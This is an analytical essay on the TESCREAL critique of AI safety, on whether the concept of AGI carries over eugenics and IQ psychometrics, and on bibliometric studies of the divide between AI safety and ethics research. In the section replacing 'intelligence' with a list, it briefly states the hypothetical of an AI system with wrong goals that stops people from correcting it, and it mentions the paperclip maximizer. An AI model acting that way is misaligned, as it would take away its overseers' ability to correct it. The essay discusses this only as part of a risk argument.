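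Shared leaders are weaker evidence of overlap among the movements' other members. Suppose there are 1,000 transhumanists and 20,000 effective altruists, and 500 people are both. Half of the transhumanists are then effective altruists, but only 2.5% of the effective altruists are transhumanists. A researcher who started with famous transhumanists would probably find many effective altruists among them, while an effective altruist in a local group might never meet a transhumanist. The real numbers could be very different, but a list of prominent people who belong to both movements doesn't show how many of the other members do.

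Cosmism has the weakest connection to the other TESCREAL movements. Its modern form comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and wanted to create minds that would succeed humans. That links Cosmism to AGI, but there is little sign that effective altruists learned anything from it.

The best-known reply is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan concedes that the acronym helps outsiders understand what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both want elections and the same laws for everyone, which a modern American might not think worth mentioning. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that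 intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars.

They disagree about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it are responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. Torres answers that the two sides want the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AGI will kill everyone. That describes many of them reasonably well. Andreessen accepted the label, at least for a while, since his Twitter profile once called him a "TESCREAList" (Torres, 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*).

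People with the same values should support opposite policies on AGI if they disagree enough about how dangerous it is. Suppose two people value paradise at 100 and extinction at −100. If one thinks AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and otherwise brings paradise, building it has an expected value of 80. If the other puts the chance of extinction at 90%, the expected value is −80. According to Brennan, Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research. Yudkowsky is therefore much closer to Torres than to Andreessen on whether anyone should build AGI now.

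An effective altruist who gives a tenth of their salary for malaria nets fits the grouping even less well. This donor may have no beliefs about posthumans or the singularity. The donation also does not resemble first-wave eugenics, since many eugenicists feared that charity and medicine kept alive people they considered unfit. Torres answers this objection in a list of replies to common questions, writing that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare "would not count as TESCREALists" and that not everyone who identifies with one of the seven movements counts as one.

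This answer is fair to the donor, but it narrows the argument. If a person can be a committed effective altruist without being a TESCREAList, then "effective altruism descends from eugenics" isn't true of the movement as a whole. Many people also fall between the two groups. Brennan mentions some who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries for nets.

Gebru has sometimes used the label much more freely. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes her saying that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Her reason was that he had written about rogue AI and prominently cited people like Bostrom. If warning about AI and citing Bostrom makes someone a member, the claim that the bundle drives fear of AI becomes true by definition. In the discussion for Truthdig, Gebru also described Bengio as a newcomer who had worked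 in AI for decades without belonging to these circles, which suggests that someone can come to fear AI without having been part of the movements' history.

A different criticism came from James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh. Their 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, compares the argument to a conspiracy theory and defends a left-wing tradition of hoping that technology will transform human life. They made their case again in *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast whose topics include the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what the alternative might be.

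Some transhumanists are socialists, so the movement isn't simply a project of right-wing billionaires. But that doesn't rebut the charge of eugenics, because many of the early eugenicists were socialists too. The comparison of the TESCREAL argument to conspiracy theories also seems too strong, because Gebru and Torres rely mostly on books, donations and conferences that their subjects never hid, and working openly for a shared goal isn't a conspiracy.

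*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) draws a more useful distinction between a *concept* and a *conception*. Almost everyone accepts the concept of justice, but people have different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, someone can accept the concept of AI safety but reject a particular conception of it, such as one that treats AGI as the desirable next stage of human history. On this view, critics should acknowledge good faith where they find it and leave the people they criticise a way to change course. A reader can therefore accept much of what Gebru and Torres say about Bostrom or Goertzel without condemning everyone who tries to make AI safe.

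Brennan's essay barely answers the charge of eugenics. It mentions technologies for selecting genes once, in passing, and Brennan later explained that a passage on eugenics had been cut because it interrupted the flow. The essay concentrates on whether these movements are extreme. Brennan argues that strange thought experiments are normal in moral philosophy, that few people act on them, and that large funders support both present and future people. This is a good reply to the claim that the seven movements think alike, but it leaves the claims about Huxley and racist attitudes unanswered.

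### Whether the old attitudes survive

Gebru and Torres say that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain "widespread within the movement to build AGI". Much of their evidence is familiar: Bostrom's email, remarks about dysgenics, respect for Charles Murray, and the PELTIV draft. Globaia adds that members of the Extropians' list worried in 1996 that the media would call them "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi, etc." Their worry shows that they knew how their discussions would look to outsiders, but it isn't evidence for or against the accuracy of that description.

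Torres explains that the first article in the Truthdig series was meant to catalogue "some of the more egregious and shocking instances". Such a catalogue can prove that prominent people have expressed prejudiced attitudes, but not that the attitudes are widespread, because nobody knows how many ordinary remarks were left out. It also can't show that the attitudes were inherited from first-wave eugenicists. To show that, a critic would need to find more prejudice in these movements than among similar people outside them, such as other highly educated technology workers.

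The authors make this comparison harder when they discuss, in an episode of the podcast Genetic Frontiers, how eugenic thinking pervades American culture, including medicine. If it does, growing up in America better explains a prejudiced remark by an effective altruist in California than Extropian influence does.

Torres also cites Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism. In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), Singer and Helga Kuhse argued that it can be right for parents and doctors to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Many disabled people find this view frightening. Singer has said that it does not apply to anyone able to want to go on living, and it is based on the expected suffering of the child and the family rather than on concern for the gene pool. The view strongly supports those who think effective altruism has a problem with disability, but it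 is weak evidence that the movement descends from eugenics.

A passage in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which influenced the movement, is more troubling for longtermists. Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries tend to be more productive and innovative. He ranked lives by their effects on others, not by race or moral worth. But the lives he ranked lower would mostly belong to people who are not white, and first-wave eugenicists also justified their rankings by what people contributed to society.

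The phrase "other things being equal" matters in practice because saving a life in a rich country costs far more than saving one with bednets. At the costs effective altruists usually cite, a donor would have to think the life in the rich country was more than 180 times as important before sending the money there. Beckstead's argument therefore gives hardly anyone a reason to stop buying nets. A critic can still object that it gives the wrong kind of reason for buying them, since a poor child's claim to help should not depend on how little it costs to save the child.

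### What drives the race to AGI

Gebru describes the history of the leading AI companies as a cycle in which people who fear AGI repeatedly set up new organisations to build it. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel put money into DeepMind, which aimed to build AGI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk and others feared what it might do and started OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then decided that it was not careful enough and founded Anthropic, with early money from Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2023 Musk signed a public call for a pause in AI development and, within months, announced a new AI company.

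The argument is most persuasive as an explanation of why people founded companies to build AGI. When DeepMind began in 2010, most AI researchers thought AGI was a fringe subject, and nobody was making money from it. Profit cannot easily explain why anyone would devote a company to AGI, but a belief that it would bring either paradise or catastrophe can. Sirius, who interviewed Torres for *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, reports that Torres thinks these ideas are dangerous because they influence very rich and powerful people. Without such people, the early laboratories might have had far less to spend.

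Beliefs explain the later spending much less well. Torres grants, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that "Microsoft and Google are of course driven by the profit motive", but considers the ideologies "no less integral". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, a financial definition that no Extropian would have used. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no obvious connection to Oxford philosophers or Californian transhumanists, also says that it wants to build AGI. Once other firms could see that large models made money, they had enough reason to compete.

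The beliefs that started these companies also differ from eugenics. Their founders thought a machine could become more intelligent than people and then improve itself very quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, in an article about machines, not about breeding better humans. Someone could accept Good's reasoning and reject everything Huxley wrote about eugenics. Goertzel's wish for "transhuman AGI" does connect AGI directly with transhumanism, and Gebru says discovering it persuaded her that the link was not "this roundabout kind of subtle thing". But Goertzel did not found any of the leading companies, and Gebru says he had little influence in her part of the field.

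The TESCREAL movements explain a good deal about who began the race to build artificial general intelligence and why it began so early, but only some of what keeps it going. The eugenic part of their history explains very little about how the race began or why it continues.

### Harms and the paper's recommendation

Gebru and Torres argue that the race hurts people who are already badly off. Jaiswal reports their complaints that companies train huge models on data too vast to document properly, that this training does great environmental damage, and that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm. In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru describes Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing material for ChatGPT. One said that five months of this left him in such a state that he lost his family. She also mentions artists whose work the companies take without permission.

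These harms matter whatever their causes, but they can be explained without eugenic history or AGI. Long before chatbots existed, social media companies hired poorly paid people to look at horrifying posts because it was cheap.

Gebru and Torres make a separate engineering argument for building systems for defined tasks. They argue that testers can check whether a system does a stated job safely, but that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is said to do anything. Systems built for narrow tasks can still do serious harm. Gebru herself warns that face recognition has led to false accusations of crime. But failures at a narrow task are easier to measure. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classified people's sex from photographs. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Nobody can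 produce a similarly complete result for a system that millions of people use for many different purposes.

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres but argues against AGI mainly on the grounds that a vague and disputed goal serves researchers badly. Its recommendation might therefore be good advice even if their history of eugenics were wrong in every detail. Even a perfectly accurate history would not show that general-purpose AI is impossible to make safe.

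### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Torres has since applied the charge of eugenics to people who want to stop AGI altogether. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (October 2025), Torres accused Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares of using concern about AI safety to "hide their radical transhumanist agenda" in their new book, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Torres fairly points out that Yudkowsky has a poor record of prediction, having once expected the singularity in 2021. But Yudkowsky has discussed transhumanism in public since he was an Extropian in the 1990s, so "hide" is an odd word. Even if he hopes for a posthuman future eventually, he may be right that companies shouldn't build superhuman AI now.

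In *TESCREAL*, a reference entry written after the paper, Torres describes a single movement that began in the early 1990s, rather than the bundle of ideologies in the paper's title. Torres traces it to twentieth-century eugenics and also to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, whose followers dreamed of settling space. Including Cosmism makes the history more accurate but eugenics less central, since the wish to colonise space could have come from the Cosmists. Calling the bundle a movement makes the objection about malaria nets harder to answer, because people usually know which movements they belong to, and few besides Andreessen have called themselves TESCREALists.

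Other critics have built on the argument. In November 2026 Silva used it to criticise AI safety for neglecting Black people. Silva argues that fear of an AI apocalypse drives these movements to develop AGI first rather than abandon it, a view close to Gebru's account of the companies. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, Silva adds that the "humanity" they promise to liberate leaves out Black and marginalised people in practice. Someone could test that claim without settling where transhumanism came from, by looking at which harms safety researchers study, whom they consult and who gains from the systems they help to build.

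## Whether the idea of general intelligence in AI carries the faults of IQ

Gebru and Torres connect AGI to eugenics through people and institutions, but other critics connect it through the idea of intelligence itself. They argue that AI researchers place every mind on a single scale of intelligence, and that this view came from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. If these critics are right, AI researchers could pass on the old habit of ranking people even if they have never read Galton.

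### One scale for every mind

The idea of intelligence as a single scale is easy to find in writing about AI risk. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote Bostrom's description of a machine that starts far below "the human baseline", reaches it, matches the combined intellect of humanity and keeps rising. They call this the linear model and reject it. An AI system can be superhuman at one task and hopeless at another, and they see no neutral way to combine the results into one score.

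Bender and Hanna (2025) are much harsher in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*. Emily Bender is a linguist, and Alex Hanna is director of research at DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded. They call the search for general intelligence "inherently racist and ableist to its core", and say talk of superintelligence relies on the same measurable quantity that psychologists used to rank people.

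A single scale of intelligence can also make clever people look little different from everyone else, though. Yudkowsky has used one that runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" and Einstein, with the last two almost touching. The label "village idiot" is insulting, but his point is that differences between people are tiny compared with the range of possible minds.

### How intelligence came to justify power

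*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) examines how people have used the concept of intelligence, rather than what intelligence is. Aristotle argued that people who possess reason are born to rule and others to obey. He thought men had more reason than women, and that a person without it was a slave by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers justified their power by appealing to God or their ancestry instead. Aristotle's argument became popular again from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted talent to replace inherited rank and colonial powers wanted to justify conquest. Colonial powers could present taking people's land as a duty by claiming that those people lacked the reasoning ability to govern themselves.

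Later, in the nineteenth century, scientists tried to rank races by skull size, and when that failed, Galton set out to measure ability directly. In 1916 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, published his version of Binet's test and predicted that such methods would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton, who later created the SAT college entrance test, used the results to rank "Nordic" people above other Europeans and Black Americans. Brigham eventually admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about stricter immigration laws.

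Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence and thinks it would be "quixotic" to abandon the word. He suggests the history still influences what people hope for and fear from AI. If people believe that the cleverest are natural masters, they will expect a cleverer machine to enslave them. Affluent white men have the most to lose, because claims of superior intellect have long been used to justify their position.

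This might explain why some people find superintelligence so frightening, but it does not show that they are wrong. Cave also suggests that people outside this elite might worry less, which a survey could test.

### What a general factor is

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that intelligence, like health, is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who writes an intelligence test has to decide which behaviour to approve of. In their view, anyone who defines AGI has to make the same decision.

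They also use an older criticism of *g*, the general factor. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He looked for a hidden quantity to explain the pattern, and his method grew into *factor analysis*. Suppose every pair of tests in a battery correlates at 0.5. A single hidden quantity, the general factor, can reproduce all these correlations if it correlates at about 0.71 with each test, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

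This calculation shows that a single cause could produce the correlations, but it doesn't show that one does. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many unrelated causes could produce them too. If a mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them, any two tests will have about 25 abilities in common, so their scores will correlate at about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. Factor analysis will find a general factor just as strong as before, even though there is no general ability. The correlations might also arise because abilities strengthen one another as a child grows. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Psychologists need other evidence, such as training experiments, to choose between these explanations.

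Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a *deflationary* reading that avoids the problem, in which *g* is shorthand for the fact that test scores correlate and doesn't explain why they do. That is enough for predicting school grades, but it doesn't support the idea that a mind contains an amount of intelligence that engineers could increase.

The same gap appears when researchers look for *g* in machines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise a 2021 study by José Hernández-Orallo and others, which applied factor analysis to AI systems' results and assumed that *g* is a real cause in humans. Systems trained with more data and computing power tend to do better at most things, so a general factor among AI systems might largely reflect how much their developers spent on training.

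*A Definition of AGI*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, is the clearest example of borrowing from psychometrics. It takes ten components from a psychometric model of human abilities and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scores 27% and the later GPT-5 scores 57%. The paper also describes current systems as "jagged", with serious weaknesses in long-term memory, and the total doesn't show this unevenness. Suppose one system scores 90% on five components and 10% on the other five, while another scores 50% on all ten. Both total 50%. If the first five components counted double, the uneven system would lead with 63%, but if the other five did, it would fall to 37%.

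Most AI researchers call a system "general" if it can do many kinds of task. The general factor in IQ research instead describes how people differ from one another. Nearly everyone can hold a conversation and recognise a face, so these abilities contribute little to differences in IQ, although they are a large part of what a human mind can do. Goertzel says that when he needed a title for a book in 2002, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The name helped distinguish more versatile systems from programs that do one thing. The critics are right about some definitions of AGI, but the term itself does not seem to have come from IQ testing.

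### The definition in the "Sparks" paper

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck released "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on their experiments with GPT-4. In one experiment, described in the *Nature* article *A test of artificial intelligence*, GPT-4 wrote code that drew a unicorn. The researchers altered the code and removed the horn, then asked GPT-4 to restore it. GPT-4 had to work out which shapes formed the head and where a horn should go, and it succeeded. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening".

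The paper's introduction took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, a 2023 episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast, Bender says she followed the citation and found an editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, first published in *The Wall Street Journal* during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. Bender had hoped the editorial would criticise the book, but it defended the science behind the book.

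The editorial defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. It also says that average IQ scores are somewhat higher among Jews and East Asians than among white people, and somewhat lower among Black and Hispanic people. Of the 131 researchers invited to sign it, 48 explicitly refused.

Bender and Hanna say that when they told Bubeck about the editorial, he and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition. They give him credit for this, but add that his team had no other source to cite for a definition of intelligence. That is wrong, because AI researchers published a collection of about 70 definitions in 2007. Bender and Hanna also say that *The Bell Curve* attributes racial differences mostly to genes, but Herrnstein and Murray called themselves agnostic about the mix of genes and environment.

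The episode is good evidence of carelessness, and of how easily AI researchers can borrow from a field whose disputes they don't know, but it is weak evidence that the findings depended on ideas about race. Deleting the definition didn't change what GPT-4 could do, such as putting the horn back on the unicorn. Bender makes a more damaging criticism of the paper's method, that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. A high score on the bar exam may indicate that a person will make a good lawyer, but nobody had shown that it indicates anything similar about a language model.

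### Reaching goals instead of scoring well

Defenders of AI-risk arguments reply that these arguments do not depend on a theory of IQ. The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep a definition of this kind.

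But a definition without IQ can still produce a single scale. Legg and Hutter turned theirs into a formula that gives every possible agent one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another counts 1,024 times less. Simple environments therefore dominate the result, and the exact weights depend on the programming language used to measure length. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* gives proposals like this as examples of presenting a choice about values as purely technical. The formula ranks agents without reference to race or class, but someone still had to choose how much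 each environment counts.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is a better reply to the charge of elitism. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. The usual example is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis contradicts Aristotle, who thought that superior reason gave some people a right to rule. If it is true, a machine's intelligence is no reason to trust it with power. People who believe that smarter minds are better ones have much less reason to fear superintelligence.

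However, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not how its supporters treat other people. Someone can accept it and still defer to the cleverest person in a group, as Cremer says effective altruists do.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that separating intelligence from the choice of goals is itself a value judgement. Intelligence could instead include the ability to tell which goals are worth pursuing, in which case an intelligent machine might refuse a bad order. They warn that researchers who leave this ability out will build machines that serve their designers and cannot question them.

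This raises a question about what kind of machine to build, but it doesn't remove the danger Bostrom describes. If intelligence includes choosing good goals, the paperclip machine is not intelligent, but it can still turn everything into paperclips.

### Replacing the word with a list

One way to test these replies is to state the case for AI risk without using the word "intelligence":

1. Companies may build AI systems that are better than the best human teams at writing software, finding security flaws, persuading people, running long projects and designing new AI systems.
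2. Developers have no reliable way to make sure that such a system has the goals they intend.
3. A system with these abilities and the wrong goals could do enormous harm and stop people from correcting it.

Any of these premises may be false, but none of them depends on IQ or ranks human beings. I. J. Good's argument about machines that improve themselves doesn't depend on IQ either, because it requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that was ahead of people in every domain would rank above them however anyone weighted the domains.

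Measured capabilities don't depend on the word's history either. If an AI system finds a flaw in a bank's software, the flaw is real regardless of what Galton believed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument, based on accumulated evidence rather than one decisive test, that current systems already have general intelligence. A reader can accept that evidence without using the label "general intelligence".

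The term "human-level AI" is harder to defend. If a system is better than people at some things and worse at others, whether it ranks above or below them overall depends on how much weight someone gives each ability.

People who replace general intelligence with a list of abilities also lose a convenient way of forecasting. If intelligence is one quantity, progress in mathematics suggests that skill at persuasion will soon follow, whereas each ability on a list needs its own evidence. Suppose an AI takeover would require five abilities, and each has a 50% chance of existing by 2035. If they all arrive together or not at all, the chance of having all five is 50%. If they are independent, it is about 3%. The actual chance is probably in between, since larger models have tended to improve at many tasks at once but still have uneven abilities. Correlations among human test scores don't establish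 how closely the abilities of machines are connected.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) makes a case for AI risk that starts by doubting the value of general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already threatens its own survival. Klotz thinks the danger comes from general intelligence itself, so even a well-aligned AGI would inherit it. The comparison favours the crabs because it sets a whole group of species against a single one. But Klotz's position shows that people can fear AGI without revering intelligence.

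### Whose abilities count

The critique is most convincing about what researchers choose to measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That definition apparently excludes a daughter's unpaid care for a sick parent, although it would include the same care from a paid nurse. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, a test few good teachers or nurses would pass.

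Physical skill is another example. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 proposal, leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why, even though such tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test that does require physical skill, in which a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. A cleaner or a carer would recognise far more of their own work in Wozniak's test. The Center for AI Safety's choice of a "well-educated adult" as its standard also shows whose abilities it had in mind.

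Cave objects to a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking, Russell and two other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Even Galton thought that achievement also took zeal and hard work. Cave worries that such praise of intelligence affects who feels welcome in AI, and cites a study of American universities which found fewer women and African Americans in fields whose members thought success required brilliance. The study shows a correlation across fields, so it can't prove that talk of brilliance keeps people out. But the pattern could come from bias in hiring or from people deciding that such a field is not for them.

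Cave also thinks the link between intelligence and professional status distorts the debate about jobs. Journalists ask whether AI will replace lawyers, while people who are already poor or marginalised are more likely to suffer from automated decisions. Lawyers may have good reason to worry, but a test of legal reasoning will not show whether a welfare agency's software wrongly cuts off a disabled claimant's benefits. That requires testing the software on cases like the claimant's.

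## What the charges have done to the credibility of AI safety

The charges of elitism and eugenics could damage AI safety if they led AI ethics researchers to refuse to work with people in the field, kept newcomers away, or gave journalists, campaigners and politicians a way to dismiss its warnings. Some writers have used them to cast doubt on warnings about AI, especially since September 2026. There is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, but little evidence that the charges are the reason, and hardly any on whether they keep newcomers away.

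### Other reasons for distrust

Effective altruism went through several scandals in one winter. FTX collapsed in November 2022, Bostrom published his email in January 2023, and in February *Time* magazine reported women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in the movement. People could have lost trust in effective altruists over any of these, so a survey that measured trust before and after that winter couldn't show how much each one contributed to a decline.

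Critics often present the scandals together. In the September 2026 article on Anthropic, Torres discusses in turn Bankman-Fried's fraud, his $35 million penthouse and an EA umbrella organisation's purchase of an $18.5 million mansion in Oxfordshire, and links to an earlier article about "Eugenic Fantasies". The fraud is a reason to be careful about letting effective altruists handle money and the mansion is a reason to doubt their frugality, but neither has anything to do with eugenics. A reader who finishes the article trusting the movement less may not know which part caused this.

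The accusation that these movements are a cult or a religion is also separate. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) covered the TESCREAL movements in May, months before the autumn's resignations, and *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) appeared in a British magazine in November. There is some colourful evidence for the accusation. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, by the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people listened to a choir and readings about the possible end of humanity. The ceremony's founder, Raymond Arnold, has called himself a "village priest".

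Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and that if working together for a better world makes a community a religion, "I'm all for religion". This answers the complaint about choirs, but not the former participants who, Duncan reports, describe the community's psychological workshops as coercive. Whether a group is coercive or has rituals, though, is a separate question from whether it supports eugenics.

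### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

Relations between AI safety and AI ethics researchers were already bad before Gebru and Torres published their paper. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Several ethics researchers objected that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harm that companies were already doing.

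Remarks by prominent people made this worse. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called the possibility that digital intelligence will replace us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Someone who has spent a career on discrimination could resent both remarks without knowing anything about Julian Huxley or the history of eugenics.

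*Views on AI aren't binary* lists ethics researchers' complaints about safety researchers, including weak evidence, a narrow membership, conflicts of interest, a larger share of the money and a habit of belittling other people's work. It also lists the claim that AI safety's concerns are rooted in eugenics, but a researcher could drop that claim and still have many reasons for distrust. A disagreement about facts underlies many of the complaints. Safety researchers generally expect that uncontrollable AI systems will become possible, while ethics researchers generally think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

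The best measurement of the gap comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. With two groups of roughly equal size, random pairing would give about 50%.

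That figure makes the fields look more separate than they are. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used both safety and ethics keywords across their papers. The study's percentages for safety, for ethics and for both together are consistent only if every author in the calculation counts as either safety or ethics, so it must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. However, a single paper with a keyword from the other field is enough for an author to count as mixed.

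Roytburg and Miller also found that few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, though most of this concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general, since the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled at random. Chains of up to five steps connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a clearer sign of separation.

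They attribute the separation to two disputes. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, and engineers say that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. Neither dispute is about eugenics. The figures combine all six years, so they can't show whether the gap widened after 2023, when Gebru and Torres began using their acronym. Yearly counts could at least test that.

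### What safety papers leave out

Silva and Oduro looked at what the two fields study instead of who works with whom. They had a language model use titles and abstracts to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. The model then reread the safety and ethics candidates and recorded their methods, the harms they mentioned and whether they discussed race. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety's share of all papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when safety papers overtook ethics papers, 1,282 to 1,213.

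Six of the eight safety papers that mention race do so only in passing, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro had stated in advance which findings would prove them wrong, such as a rise in research on race at the mainstream conferences where safety was growing, but they found no such rise.

The obvious weakness is that each paper can have only one class, so work on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Silva and Oduro concede that this makes the finding that research on race falls under ethics "partly true by construction".

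The classification rule greatly affects the share of safety research that focuses on race. Silva and Oduro mention papers showing that filters for toxic language, and some methods of training AI systems to behave well, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers could easily count as safety research, because they test whether safety measures work. There are only about half a dozen of them, so including them would leave race-focused work at under half a percent of safety research. Including all 254 race-focused papers in the study would raise the share to about 10%, but would be just as arbitrary as including none.

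Silva and Oduro therefore offer three checks that they say do not depend on the classes. One is how often safety papers mention race at all. This check still depends partly on the classes, because the rules already exclude the papers most likely to mention race. But the rules allow a safety paper to mention race as one example among several, and hardly any did.

Vocabulary is another check, and only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers describe racial harm even partly in the language of safety. But "bias" and "fairness", which are typical of ethics research, are also the ordinary words for racial harm, so people who thought racial harm was a grave safety problem might well use them too.

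The third check, where the papers appeared, is the most independent. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers, though they published only about a third of ethics papers overall. The four machine-learning conferences published 30 race-focused papers out of almost 53,000 in total. That is remarkably few, but the figure covers machine learning as a whole, and most people who publish at those conferences have no connection with AI safety.

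The study also gives a good reason not to infer researchers' attitudes from the topics missing from their papers. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about AI control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. If eight mentions of race prove that safety researchers don't care about race, then 28 papers on the dangers they talk about most would suggest that they hardly care about catastrophe either. A better explanation is that these conferences reward work that produces a benchmark score. Automated metrics appear in 94% of the safety papers, and data from human participants in about 1%. Much work on catastrophic risk also appears in company reports and preprints, which the study leaves out.

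Silva and Oduro explain the neglect of race differently. They call it "not an accident, then, but a feature of the communities' intellectual roots", and cite Gebru and Torres on those roots. Their count doesn't test that explanation, but it does give ethics researchers a practical grievance that doesn't depend on intellectual history. A fast-growing field that promises to protect humanity rarely examines how its own tools treat Black users.

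### Newcomers and surveys

Evidence that the charges have kept people out of AI safety is almost entirely anecdotal. JSc was ashamed to admit at parties to being an effective altruist, and some Black students at Oxford were upset at the thought of sharing a department with Bostrom. Neither case shows that anybody turned down a job or a research project. Silva's career is at least slight evidence to the contrary, since Silva did most of the work on the study during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. Some people who think the field has a problem with race have joined it to change it.

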